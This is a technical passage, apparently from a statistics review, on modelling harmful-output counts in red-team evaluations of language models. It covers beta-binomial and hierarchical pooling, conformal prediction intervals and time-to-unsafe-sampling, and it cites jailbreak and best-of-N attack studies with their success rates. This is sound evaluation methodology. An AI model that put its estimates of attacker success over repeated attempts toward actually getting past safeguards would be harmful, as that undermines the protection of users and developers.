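The hurdle model does not distinguish zeros due to luck from zeros due to safety. Its θ is the harmful-prompt share, 10% in the example. That share depends on m, the number of responses per prompt, so a hurdle model fitted to 20 responses per prompt cannot predict the share for 40 without further assumptions.

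The next table compares the example with two of these models. The zero-inflated binomial uses the maximum-likelihood parameters, which are those that make the observed counts most probable. The beta-binomial uses α = 0.022 and β = 1.085, which give it the same mean and variance as the example.

| Harmful count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 to 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated binomial | 270 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 11 | 0.003 |
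| Beta-binomial | 278 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompts in the example | 270 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The 270 zeros are weak evidence of a safe class, because the beta-binomial has no such class and still predicts zeros for about 93% of prompts, slightly more than the pool contains. When fitted by maximum likelihood, it puts the harm rate at 2.2% and predicts 270 zeros. The zero-inflated binomial matches the zeros exactly but fits the other prompts badly, because it gives every susceptible prompt the same harm probability of about 20%. An evaluator who wants a safe class would also have to let the harm probability vary among the other prompts, and that variation would already account for most of the zeros.

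No finite number of responses can reliably distinguish a prompt that never draws harm from one that very rarely does. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.001 gives 20 clean responses 98% of the time. Suppose the evaluators sampled another 20 responses to each of the 270 prompts that had produced no harmful responses. If all 270 had a harm probability of 0.001, the evaluators would almost certainly see at least one harmful response. If the probability were 0.00001, the second round would be clean 95% of the time, and they could not tell that result from one produced by prompts that never draw harm.

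The models also differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. The beta distribution above puts about three-quarters of prompts below a harm probability of one in a million. It makes no difference to an estimate of the harm rate whether those prompts are safe or only nearly safe, but it does matter if an attacker can make a million attempts. That part of the distribution can't be checked with a pool of 300 prompts.

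### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between estimating each prompt's harm probability from its own responses alone and giving every prompt the average of the whole pool. A hierarchical model does this by treating the prompts' probabilities as draws from a shared distribution, which it estimates from the same data. The beta-binomial model is a simple example. According to a tutorial review, *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), some statisticians recommend partial pooling as the default in Bayesian analysis, though it usually takes a lot of computation.

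The compromise is a weighted average. *PEBS* (2026), which corrects for the habits of individual human raters when developers train models on their ratings, uses the standard form:

estimate = ω × (own rate) + (1 − ω) × (pooled rate), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and V is the sampling variance of one group's observed rate. If each prompt in the example is a group, τ² is about 0.0093 and V averages 0.0005, so ω is 0.95. A prompt with no harmful responses in 20 gets an estimated harm probability of 0.1% instead of zero, and a prompt with 18 gets 85% instead of 90%. The adjustment is small because, with 20 responses per prompt, the sampling variance is much smaller than the variance between prompts.

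Pooling across severity strata is harder because the example has only three. The observed rates in the low- and medium-severity strata, 2.7% and 1.2%, differ by 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.1, so it is unclear whether the true rates differ. The formula fails for the high-severity stratum because all 30 counts are zero. The estimated V is then zero and ω is 1, so the estimate stays at 0% with no allowance for error.

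A Bayesian model avoids that failure by starting from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate before the stratum's data come in. Here the rate is the share of high-severity prompts that would produce a harmful output within 20 tries. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has roughly the same effect as having already seen *a* prompts that produced harm and *b* that did not. After 30 prompts with no harmful output, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + 30). In the other two strata, 30 of 270 prompts (11%) produced harm, and two of the priors in this table use that rate as their mean.

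| Prior for the share | Prior mean | Mean after 0 of 30 | 95% upper limit after 0 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all shares equally likely | 50% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Beta(1, 8), weak pull towards the other strata | 11% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| Beta(10, 80), strong pull towards the other strata | 11% | 8.3% | 13% |
| Beta(1, 299), optimistic | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

With the same clean record, the upper limit ranges from 0.9% to 13% depending on the prior. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, which is a different guarantee from that of a confidence interval. The strong prior gives a higher limit than the exact 9.5% because it assumes that a model handles severe requests much as it handles mild ones. The optimistic prior gives almost the same limit with or without the 30 prompts. A full hierarchical model would estimate from the data how strongly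 to pull the strata's rates together, but three strata contain little information about this, so the limit would still depend largely on a prior. An evaluator who publishes a pooled limit for a stratum with no events should therefore also publish the prior and the limit under a different prior.

Limited evidence suggests that partial pooling improves estimates in AI evaluations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with a language model or with only the internet. The researchers fitted participant-level models with separate effects for each task and partial pooling across tasks. They chose the pooled model by cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts observations left out of the fit. *HSPR* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to estimate an agent's full score on software-agent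 benchmarks. Removing the hierarchy raised the average error across 133 agent configurations from 1.66 to 1.81 percentage points, but the improvement from including it is uncertain because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.30, just includes zero.

Pooling can also change conclusions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested for the same effect in nine experimental conditions. When the conditions were analysed separately, six supported the conclusion that the effect was negligible, and after partial pooling all nine did. The noisiest conditions moved furthest towards the average, as the weighting formula implies. That is reasonable if the nine conditions are alike. In a safety evaluation, though, the noisy group may be the small high-severity stratum, and pulling its estimate towards the average could hide the difference the evaluators are looking for.

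### Fits to red-team data

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the running example in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They study jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. For each harmful query, they make n attempts, each with a newly sampled attack, response and judge's verdict, and count the successes. They fit a beta-binomial to the counts by maximum likelihood.

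A simpler method is to compute each query's success fraction and fit a beta distribution to those fractions. Feng and colleagues reject it because it treats the fractions as exact, even though they are mostly noise when each query has few attempts. In the running example, the simpler method would assign 270 prompts a harm probability of exactly zero. The beta-binomial also allows a different number of attempts for each query. The fitted α and β describe one combination of attacker, model, judge and query set, so they may differ if any of these changes.

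Feng and colleagues report that the beta assumption passed goodness-of-fit checks. But to forecast success over more attempts, they favour a formula that starts from the observed success rate and takes only α from the fit, partly because the true distribution may not be a beta. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses the same kind of model for tests of ability, adding a beta-binomial layer to its predictions of whether a model will solve a question at least once in k tries. It uses 1,400 questions, with ten samples for each question and model configuration. The usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is too optimistic if p is an average over questions that differ in difficulty.

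Most other red-team evaluations that model clustering use mixed-effects regression. It predicts the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), from features such as the model under attack, and includes a random intercept for each prompt that shifts the log-odds for every response to that prompt. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 363 attack scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Nine raters per language scored every response for harm from 1 to 5, producing 52,272 ratings. The regression had random intercepts for the prompts and for the 18 raters. An attack counted as successful if a rater scored the response above 1. By that low standard, the success rates were 41% for Pixtral Large, 33% for Qwen Omni, 15% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Spanish, however, Qwen Omni was more vulnerable than Pixtral Large.

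Each model answered each version of a prompt only once, so the 52,272 ratings cover 5,808 responses, and we can't tell whether a harmful response was typical for its prompt or a rare accident. The prompt intercept is also the same for all four models. If only Pixtral Large responds harmfully to a prompt, the nine ratings of that response tend to rise together, and neither kind of intercept accounts for this. Ford and colleagues estimate that the odds of a higher harm rating are 9.6 times as high for Pixtral Large as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their 95% interval of 9.0 to 10.4 is probably too narrow.

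These priors suit common harms better than rare ones. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on the baseline log-odds puts only about a 2% probability on a harm rate below 1.8%, and about 0.03% on a rate below 0.1%. This hardly matters with thousands of ratings and success rates above 10%. But an evaluator who used the same prior on a stratum with no events would be assuming that harm is common.

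A mixed model's coefficients also can't be read directly as harm rates. In the predecessor study on the same English prompts, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), the coefficient for Pixtral 12B was 4.27 relative to GPT-4o, which corresponds to odds about 70 times as high. The raw success rates on prompts with images were 61% and 8%, so the raw odds differed by a factor of 17. On text-only prompts, they differed by a factor of 4. Much of the gap between the mixed model's odds ratio and the raw ones is normal, because the coefficient compares two models on the same prompt with the same participant, and an odds ratio shrinks when one averages over prompts with very different baseline odds. To get a harm rate, the evaluator has to average the mixed model's predicted probabilities over the prompt population.

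Random intercepts help only if they match the real clusters in the data. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how red-teamers' instructions affect the results. They wrote 45 sets of instructions from five real templates, had a model generate 100 attacks from each set, and ran the attacks on five target models. Their regression on the 20,812 usable responses had random intercepts for the template, the type of risk and the target model, but none for the attack or the instruction set. Instruction length, level of detail, worked examples and definitions of harm all had significant effects in this regression.

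Each of those features belongs to the instruction set, so the 20,812 responses contain only 45 separate cases. With about 460 responses per set, a leftover correlation of 0.01 within sets would give a design effect of 5.6. Dividing the test statistics by 5.6, a rough correction, would leave only the effect of length significant. Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker, which is some reassurance, although the second run started from the same five templates.

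None of these evaluations estimates a class of perfectly safe prompts. Ready-made software for analysing repeated runs is also immature. The toolkit in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers intervals for evaluations with several runs per item, but its developers have not yet reported validating them. They chose frequentist methods overall but concede that one of the intervals they recommend is evidence for Bayesian methods.

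### More prompts or more responses

Modelling the differences between prompts also helps evaluators decide how to spend a budget. With n prompts, m responses to each and a harm rate of μ, the variance of the estimated rate is

μ(1 − μ) × [ρ/n + (1 − ρ)/(nm)].

More responses per prompt reduce only the second term. In the example, infinitely many responses to the same 300 prompts would cut the standard error from 0.57 to 0.56 percentage points. Spreading the same 6,000 responses over more prompts would reduce it far more.

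| Prompts | Responses per prompt | 95% margin for a 2% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | ± 1.1 points |
| 600 | 10 | ± 0.8 points |
| 1,200 | 5 | ± 0.6 points |
| 3,000 | 2 | ± 0.4 points |
| 6,000 | 1 | ± 0.35 points |

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern for the shape of the distribution in a simulation. They generated data for 159 queries with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and varied the number of attempts per query. Estimates from 10 attempts were much tighter than those from 5, but those from 50 were nearly as tight as those from 1,000. Adding queries, however, keeps improving the estimates, because the variances of the estimated α and β are inversely proportional to the number of queries.

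The table treats new prompts as free, and expert-written ones are expensive. If a prompt costs c times as much as a response, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With a ρ of 0.47, evaluators should sample about 10 responses per prompt if a prompt costs 100 times as much as a response, and 20 if it costs about 360 times as much. In any case, they need more than one response per prompt to learn anything about ρ.

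For a stratum with no harmful responses, repeats do not lower the exact limit on the harm rate at all, and the 9.5% for the high-severity prompts is one case of a general result. Suppose the harm probability p varies between prompts in some unknown way, with mean μ. The chance that one random prompt gives m clean responses is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ. Since 1 − p lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power cannot increase it, so (1 − p)ᵐ ≤ 1 − p. The average is therefore at most 1 − μ, and the chance that all n prompts are clean satisfies

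P(all clean) ≤ (1 − μ)ⁿ.

The two sides are equal in the worst case described earlier, where some prompts always produce harmful outputs and the rest never do, so no tighter bound holds for every possible distribution. Setting the right-hand side to 5% again gives the exact limit, which does not depend on m.

A beta-binomial model allows repeats to lower the limit. If ρ in the high-severity stratum is 0.47, as in the whole pool, 20 clean responses to each of the 30 prompts give an upper limit of 2.6% on the harm rate, and 1,000 clean responses to each would give 1.2%. Dividing the 600 responses by the design effect and using the exact formula would give 4.9%, but Kaur advises against this because an effective sample size isn't a count of real trials. The improvement from 9.5% to 2.6% depends on the shape of the beta distribution and on a correlation taken from milder prompts, and there is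 almost no way to check either in a stratum with no harmful responses.

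## The case for conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction does not assume a shape for the distribution of harm probabilities. Its advocates think an interval should be valid whatever distribution the counts follow. The method requires only that the next prompt be exchangeable with the prompts already tested. In *Conformal Prediction*, a review of the theory, Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Gammerman and colleagues.

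The result is a prediction interval for the number of harmful responses to the next prompt, and it can't replace a confidence interval for the harm rate. Suppose the evaluators sampled one response to each of 300 prompts and six were harmful. The 90% and 95% prediction intervals would both contain only 0. They would be the same if only one response had been harmful, although the observed harm rate would be one-sixth as high.

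### From scores to an interval

Split conformal prediction is the easiest version to run. Evaluators divide their labelled prompts into a training set and a calibration set of n prompts, and choose an error rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. (This α has nothing to do with the shape parameter of the beta distribution.) They then take four steps:

1. Fit any model to the training set, to predict a prompt's harmful count from features such as its topic or the type of attack.
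2. Score each calibration prompt by how far its count is from the prediction. The usual score is the absolute error, |count − prediction|.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new prompt, include every count whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error, the interval is the prediction plus or minus q.

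The calibration prompts must be separate from the training prompts because a model's errors on its own training data tend to be smaller than its errors on new data. If the required rank k is larger than the number of calibration prompts n, no score has that rank, and the interval must include every possible count. To avoid this, a 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration prompts, a 95% interval needs 19, and a 99% interval needs 99.

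In the running example, the simplest fit predicts a count of zero for every prompt, so the score is the count. That fit involves no training, so all 300 prompts can serve as the calibration set. For a 90% interval, the rank is ⌈301 × 0.9⌉, or 271. The 270 smallest scores are 0 and the 271st is 1, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. The next table compares the conformal limits with those from the two models fitted earlier, treating the fitted parameters as exact.

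| Upper limit for the next prompt's count | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated binomial | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Beta-binomial | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Conformal | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The conformal limits are close to those of the beta-binomial, which fits the counts fairly well. The zero-inflated binomial fits the harmful prompts badly, and five of the 300 have counts above its 99% limit of 6. An evaluator using that model would have had to notice the poor fit to avoid the error. The conformal calculation doesn't depend on that check because it doesn't use a model of the counts.

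### Why the coverage holds

The proof only compares ranks. Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and let S be the new prompt's score. Because the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, S is equally likely to have any rank among them. The interval contains the new prompt's count exactly when S is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score.

If S is in place k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so q is above S and the interval contains the count. If S is in place k + 1 or higher, at least k calibration scores are below it, so q is below S and the interval misses. The interval is therefore right in k of the n + 1 equally likely cases:

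P(S ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 300 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the coverage would be 271/301, or 90.03%.

This argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the counts or the quality of the fitted model. A poor model makes the interval wider but leaves it valid. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since the interval from 0 to 20 contains every possible count. Zeni and colleagues therefore treat interval width as a second measure, worth comparing only between valid methods.

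The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new prompts, so an interval built from one unlucky set can have lower coverage.

### Ties at zero

Red-team counts violate the assumption that no two scores are equal, because 270 of the 300 scores in the example are zero. The lower bound on coverage still holds. If we broke every tie at random, S would again be equally likely to take each of the n + 1 places. Whenever S took place k or lower, it would be no larger than q, so the coverage is at least k/(n + 1).

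The upper bound on coverage no longer holds when there are ties, because S can land above place k and still equal q, in which case the interval contains the count. In the example, the 90% limit of 1 holds for 284 of the 300 prompts, or 94.7%. If the population had the same distribution of counts as the pool, about 47% of fresh pools of 300 would have 271 or more zeros and give a limit of 0. Nearly all the others would give a limit of 1. Average coverage across these pools would be about 92.5%.

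Exceeding a 90% target by a few points is harmless, but the errors are a problem because they all fall on prompts that drew harmful responses. The limit of 1 holds for all 270 prompts with no harmful responses but for only 14 of the 30 with at least one. If one of those 14 had drawn none, the pool would have had 271 zeros, and the 90% limit would have been 0 for every prompt. That limit would satisfy the guarantee but fail for every prompt that draws a harmful response.

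Statisticians can remove the overshoot, as Zeni and colleagues explain, by randomising. For each candidate count y, they compute a p-value, the share of all n + 1 scores at least as large as the candidate's own, and multiply the number of tied scores by a random number τ between 0 and 1:

p(y) = (number of larger scores + τ × number of tied scores) / (n + 1).

The set of predicted counts includes y if p(y) is greater than α, which makes the coverage exactly 1 − α. For a count of 1 in the example, 16 scores are larger and 15 are tied, including the candidate's own, so p(1) is (16 + 15τ)/301. This exceeds 0.1 only if τ is above 0.94. The exact method would therefore predict only 0 about 94% of the time, and would cover fewer harmful prompts than the ordinary method. Its safety limit would also depend on a random draw, and few evaluators would want to publish such a limit.

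Rescaling the counts doesn't help either. As Zeni and colleagues note, the prediction set depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every count or taking its logarithm would not change the limits.

A better prediction model can reduce coverage for the harmful prompts. Suppose the evaluators predict each prompt's count using its stratum's average from an earlier pool, and that those averages were the same as in the current pool: 0.54 for low severity, 0.24 for medium and 0 for high. The 271st smallest error is 0.54, so the interval contains the counts 0 and 1 for a low-severity prompt and only 0 for the others. The intervals cover the counts for 281 of the 300 prompts, which is above the target, but for only 11 of the 30 harmful ones. They miss all six harmful prompts in the medium stratum.

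### Calibration by outcome class

An evaluator can instead demand 90% coverage among the prompts that draw harm. Class-conditional calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, does this by ranking the scores separately for each class of outcome. For a class y with n_y calibration items, the threshold q_y is the score with rank

k_y = ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉

among the items of that class. The prediction set includes a candidate outcome if its score is at most the threshold for its own class. The rank argument then applies inside each class, provided that the new item is exchangeable with the calibration items of the same class.

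In the example, the classes are prompts with no harmful responses and prompts with at least one. The second class has 30 prompts, so the rank for 90% is ⌈31 × 0.9⌉, or 28, and the 28th smallest count among them is 12. The prediction set also has to include 0, because most prompts have that count and the evaluators have no features that could rule it out. Every prompt therefore gets the interval from 0 to 12.

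| Target | Limit with all prompts ranked together | Harmful prompts within it | Limit with harmful prompts ranked alone | Harmful prompts within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 14 of 30 | 12 | 28 of 30 |
| 95% | 2 | 21 of 30 | 18 | 30 of 30 |
| 99% | 12 | 28 of 30 | 20, the maximum | 30 of 30 |

The classes here are outcomes, which nobody knows until the responses are in. Evaluators who want 90% coverage within each severity stratum can instead rank the scores separately within each stratum, but this provides a different guarantee, which has its own difficulties.

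Tests in other fields suggest that the gap in the table is typical of rare outcomes. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) compared the two kinds of calibration on 15 public data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, such as card fraud or machine failure. The rarer outcome made up 0.17% to 30% of cases, depending on the data set. They trained seven kinds of classifier and scored each candidate label by one minus its estimated probability.

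When all items were ranked together, prediction sets with a 90% coverage target contained the true label for only 30.5% of the rare cases on average. Two other scores, which add up the probabilities of the most likely labels, raised this to 55.6% and 48.7%. Ranking each class separately raised it to 92.2%. The worst case was a set of heavy-truck records, 1.7% of which had a failure in the air-pressure system. Under some classifiers, the joint ranking covered 0.8% of these failures, while the separate ranking covered 89.8%.

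A valid method can miss nearly every failure when failures are rare. If 1.7% of cases are failures, a method whose prediction sets miss all of them and cover everything else has 98.3% coverage. Any outcome rarer than α can go entirely uncovered without breaking the overall guarantee. In the running example, harmful prompts make up 10% of the pool, so a 90% coverage target (α = 10%) is at that boundary.

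*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) found the same pattern in models that screen chemical compounds for use as drugs. On three of the paper's data sets, overall coverage reached the 90% target while coverage of the rare class was 64.8%, 38.9% and 4.2%. Accuracy also stayed high, so neither of the usual summary figures revealed the problem. Separate ranking fixed it on all four data sets tested.

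The extra coverage makes predictions less specific. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, the average number of labels in a prediction set rose from 1.04 to 1.36, and the share of cases without a single clear label rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. They suggest sending those cases to a human reviewer. The gap in their main comparison is large enough to be convincing, but their confidence interval for the improvement, 58 to 65 percentage points, is probably too narrow, because they treated 315 combinations of data set, classifier and settings as separate cases when there were only 15 data sets. They also write that one way of recalibrating the classifier made the sets smaller, but their table shows the sets growing.

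Small classes cause a further problem. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that thresholds for classes with few calibration items are noisy and often lead to overly large prediction sets. In the running example, if one of the three prompts with 12 harmful responses had drawn 18, the 90% limit for the harmful class would rise from 12 to 18. An evaluation with fewer than nine harmful prompts would have no 90% limit below 20. Some methods group classes with similar scores to steady the thresholds, which helps with hundreds of labels but can't when the only classes are harmless and harmful.

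### Zero or an interval

Another remedy is to score a count of zero differently from a positive count. The score for zero can be a classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt draws a harmful output, so zero scores low on prompts rated safe and high on prompts rated dangerous. The score for a positive count can be its distance from the predicted count. The two scores are on different scales, so the evaluators must choose how to weight them before ranking them together.

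Both this approach and class-conditional calibration can produce a prediction set with a gap, such as 0 together with 9 to 18. Such a set may be the right one to report for red-team counts, even though statisticians often dislike sets with gaps. The model may either resist a prompt entirely or fail on it most of the time, and an interval from 0 to 18 would hide that.

A two-step design avoids gaps. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs*, Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to the records of 631 hospital patients, many of whose doses did not change between visits. A classifier first identified the patients likely to need a change, and a second model predicted the size of the change with a conformal interval. The intervals were shorter than those from conventional conformal methods and maintained overall coverage.

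Classification-powered conformal inference (CPCI), a method from May 2026, derives a coverage guarantee for the whole two-step procedure. If the classifier's estimated probability of a non-zero outcome is below a threshold, the prediction is just {0}. Otherwise it is an interval around the second model's prediction. Let r be the share of items that the classifier calls zero, b the share of those that really are zero, and g the coverage of the intervals for the rest. The overall coverage is

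rb + (1 − r)g.

For a target of 1 − α, the intervals therefore need a coverage of

g = (1 − α − rb)/(1 − r).

The user estimates b on a validation set and works out g, then uses a calibration set to find how wide the intervals must be to reach g. The user can also try different thresholds and keep the one that gives the shortest intervals on average.

There are three proven results about CPCI. The first is that, for any classifier, any prediction model and any fixed r, the overall coverage is at least the target minus 1/m, where m is the number of items in the calibration set. With a 90% target and 300 calibration prompts, coverage is at least 89.7%. This is an average over the validation sets that the user might have drawn. If a particular validation set overstates b, g will be too low, and so will the coverage.

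The second result guards against an unlucky validation set by lowering the estimate of b. For a validation set of v items, the corrected estimate is

b − (C/r)√(ln v / v),

where C is a constant greater than 2. The coverage guarantee then holds for the validation set in hand, with a probability of at least 1 − v^(1 − C²/2), and it still holds if the user picks r from the data.

The correction requires a large validation set. It adds C√(ln v / v) to the numerator in the formula for g, and g can't exceed 100%. With the developers' value of 5/2 for C and a 90% target, the printed formula can give a finite interval only if v is above about 5,400, even if the classifier is never wrong about zeros. It needs this much data partly because it allows a failure probability of only about one in 85 million at that size. If the evaluators accepted a 5% chance of failure, Hoeffding's inequality would require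 about 150 validation prompts for a threshold fixed in advance. Anyone with fewer than about 5,400 validation prompts should check how the published code applies the correction before claiming the stronger guarantee.

The third result is that, as the validation and calibration sets grow, the average interval length approaches the shortest that the two-step design can achieve. This result assumes bounded data and some smoothness, and it compares CPCI only with other procedures that predict either {0} or an interval of one fixed width.

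### Tests of the two-step method

The developers tested CPCI on artificial data with four predictors. They generated outcomes from a linear or a non-linear formula with random noise, then set the lowest 75% to zero. They split each sample of 1,000 to 5,000 items equally into a training set, a validation set and two calibration sets. Over 1,000 repetitions of each set-up, overall coverage stayed around the 90% target. CPCI's prediction sets were on average more than 60% shorter than those of ordinary split conformal prediction in the linear case, and CPCI also did better in the non-linear case. Its sets were also shorter than those from class-conditional calibration and from separate scores for zero and non-zero outcomes.

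They also used 9,358 hourly records from a roadside air-quality monitor in an Italian city. The outcome was the carbon monoxide concentration, with every reading below a chosen percentile set to zero. The table gives the average length of the prediction sets in milligrams per cubic metre. The first two methods used linear models, and all four had 90% coverage.

| Method | 40% zeros | 60% zeros | 80% zeros |
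|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 2.06 | 2.61 | 3.15 |
| CPCI | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Class-conditional calibration | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Separate scores | 1.61 | 2.12 | 2.34 |

When 40% of the values were zero, class-conditional calibration gave the shortest prediction sets, though 641 of the 1,535 sets it produced on the test data had a gap. When 80% were zero, CPCI's sets were 94% shorter than those from ordinary split conformal prediction.

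These tests differ greatly from red teaming. The non-zero outcomes in both are continuous, whereas a non-zero harmful count is a whole number from 1 to 20. The developers did not test CPCI on AI outputs. The zeros in their tests are also unusually easy to predict. In the simulations, an item is zero because its underlying value is low, so the same four predictors determine both whether it is zero and how large it is otherwise. Whether a model will comply with a new attack may be much harder to predict from the text of the prompt. If no feature separates harmful prompts from the rest, the first step cannot identify them.

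### The coverage left for harmful prompts

The short intervals also come at a cost that overall coverage conceals. Suppose the classifier predicts zero for 80% of prompts and is right about 99% of those. These predictions alone contribute 79.2 percentage points of coverage. To reach 90% overall, the intervals for the other 20% of prompts need to hold only 54% of the time:

(0.90 − 0.80 × 0.99)/0.20 = 0.54.

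Those are the prompts that the classifier flagged as dangerous.

The problem is worse in the running example. Its 300 prompts would divide into 240 predicted zeros, of which about 238 drew no harm, and 60 flagged prompts, of which about 32 drew no harm and 28 did. Harmless prompts make up 54% of the flagged group before the counts are rounded, so an interval containing only 0 would achieve the required coverage for that group and miss every harmful prompt in it. A perfect classifier would not help, because the 270 true zeros would supply the full 90% coverage and the intervals for the 30 harmful prompts could all miss the true values.

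Choosing r to minimize average interval length adds to the risk, because the easiest way to shorten the average is to allow errors where the intervals would otherwise be long. In red-team data, those are the prompts with high and unpredictable harmful counts. The air-quality results probably reflect this too. With 80% zeros and a perfect classifier, the intervals for polluted hours would need to contain the true value only half the time, and the main measures the developers report for these tests do not include coverage among truly non-zero outcomes.

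An evaluator could separately require 90% coverage among the flagged prompts, which would raise overall coverage in the example to 97.2%. Coverage of the prompts that draw harm could still be as low as 72%, because all the errors in the flagged group might fall on such prompts and the classifier has already missed a few others that draw harm. To guarantee 90% coverage for harmful prompts, the evaluator has to calibrate on them directly, as class-conditional calibration does, and accept longer intervals.

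### The classifier's own doubt

A two-step method also treats the classifier's borderline decisions as certain. A prompt just below the threshold gets {0} and a prompt just above it gets a full interval, even though the classifier scores them almost the same. In *CASCADE Conformal Prediction*, Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this problem for predictions about Parkinson's medication. They argue that a hard threshold discards the classifier's uncertainty, so predictions for borderline patients look more reliable than they are.

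Their method, CASCADE, makes the second step depend on how uncertain the first one was. A technique called Venn-Abers calibration gives each patient two estimates of the probability of a dose change, one on the supposition that the patient needs a change and one on the supposition that the patient doesn't. The gap between the estimates, u, measures the classifier's uncertainty. CASCADE computes a scaling factor

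σ = 1 + s(u/ū − 1),

where ū is the average gap and s is a sensitivity that the user chooses. It divides each calibration error by the patient's σ, ranks the results as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and multiplies the resulting threshold by the new patient's σ. If s is 0.5, a patient whose gap is twice the average gets an interval 50% wider than that of a patient with an average gap.

CASCADE puts every patient's error into a single ranking, so it doesn't split a small calibration set into smaller groups. With an 80% target, it kept its overall coverage and made the intervals 38.9% narrower for the patients the classifier was most confident about.

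The gap u measures how precisely the classifier estimates the probability, which is different from how close that probability is to a half. If plenty of calibration data showed that prompts of a certain kind draw harmful outputs half the time, the two estimates would be nearly equal and CASCADE would give such a prompt a narrow interval, even though its outcome is as uncertain as it can be. The main evaluation also included only patients whose doses changed, so that the classifier's errors wouldn't affect the results. Evaluators of an AI model can't select new prompts this way, because they don't know which ones will draw harmful outputs until the model has answered.

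## Predicting how many tries pass before a harmful output

A prompt that produces a harmful response once in 100 tries and one that does so once in 100 million will usually both have produced none after 20 tries. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose instead predicting the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, which is the number of responses up to and including the first harmful one. If a prompt's first 20 responses are harmless, its T is unknown but greater than 20.

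Statisticians call such an observation censored. The term comes from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death. Some patients leave a trial or outlive it, so researchers know only that they survived to a certain date. In red teaming, the censoring time C is the sampling budget, the largest number of responses that the evaluators will sample for a prompt. They record whichever of T and C is smaller. Treating C as the true T would make clean prompts look more dangerous than they are. Dropping the clean prompts would be worse, since it would remove 270 of the 300 prompts in the running example.

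The method gives each new prompt a lower predictive bound L, and T should be at least L for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. A bound of 50 is a prediction that the first 49 responses will be harmless. A developer could use these bounds to limit how often users may regenerate a reply, or to apply stricter checks to prompts with low bounds.

### Tries and probabilities

If responses to a prompt are independent and each has harm probability p, T follows a geometric distribution:

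P(T > t) = (1 − p)ᵗ.

The average of T is 1/p, but harm often comes much sooner. The number of tries q that serves as a lower bound with error rate τ is

q = ⌈ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)⌉.

If each try has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful output, the first one takes 1,000 tries on average, and there is a 90% chance that it takes at least 106. If the chance is one in a million, this 90% lower bound rises to about 105,000 tries.

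These formulas fail if the harm probability changes from one try to the next, for example because an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal. But T is still a single number for each prompt, and the coverage proof uses only how T varies across prompts. The proof requires independent prompts from one distribution and allows any dependence between responses to the same prompt. Davidov and colleagues use the geometric formula to fit their prediction model, so dependence could make the model less accurate and its bounds less informative. The guarantee would still hold if new prompts went through the same procedure.

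T also describes repeated tries at one prompt rather than tries at many prompts. In Feng and colleagues' beta model, an attacker who picks a new query at random for each of N tries succeeds with probability 1 − (β/(α + β))ᴺ, as if every try had the average harm probability. With the running example's average of 2%, 20 such tries would produce at least one harmful output 33% of the time, compared with 10% for 20 tries at one randomly chosen prompt.

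For a whole population of prompts, evaluators can estimate the distribution of T without a prediction model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how far AI agents assist with illicit tasks, counts the attack strategies tried before the first success and applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics. If n_k scenarios are still under test at step k and d_k of them have their first success there, the estimated share that survives s steps is

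S(s) = Π (k = 1 to s) (1 − d_k/n_k).

When every prompt has the same budget, the estimate is one minus the share of prompts that produce a harmful output within s tries. The estimator is more useful when budgets differ, but it gives one curve for all prompts.

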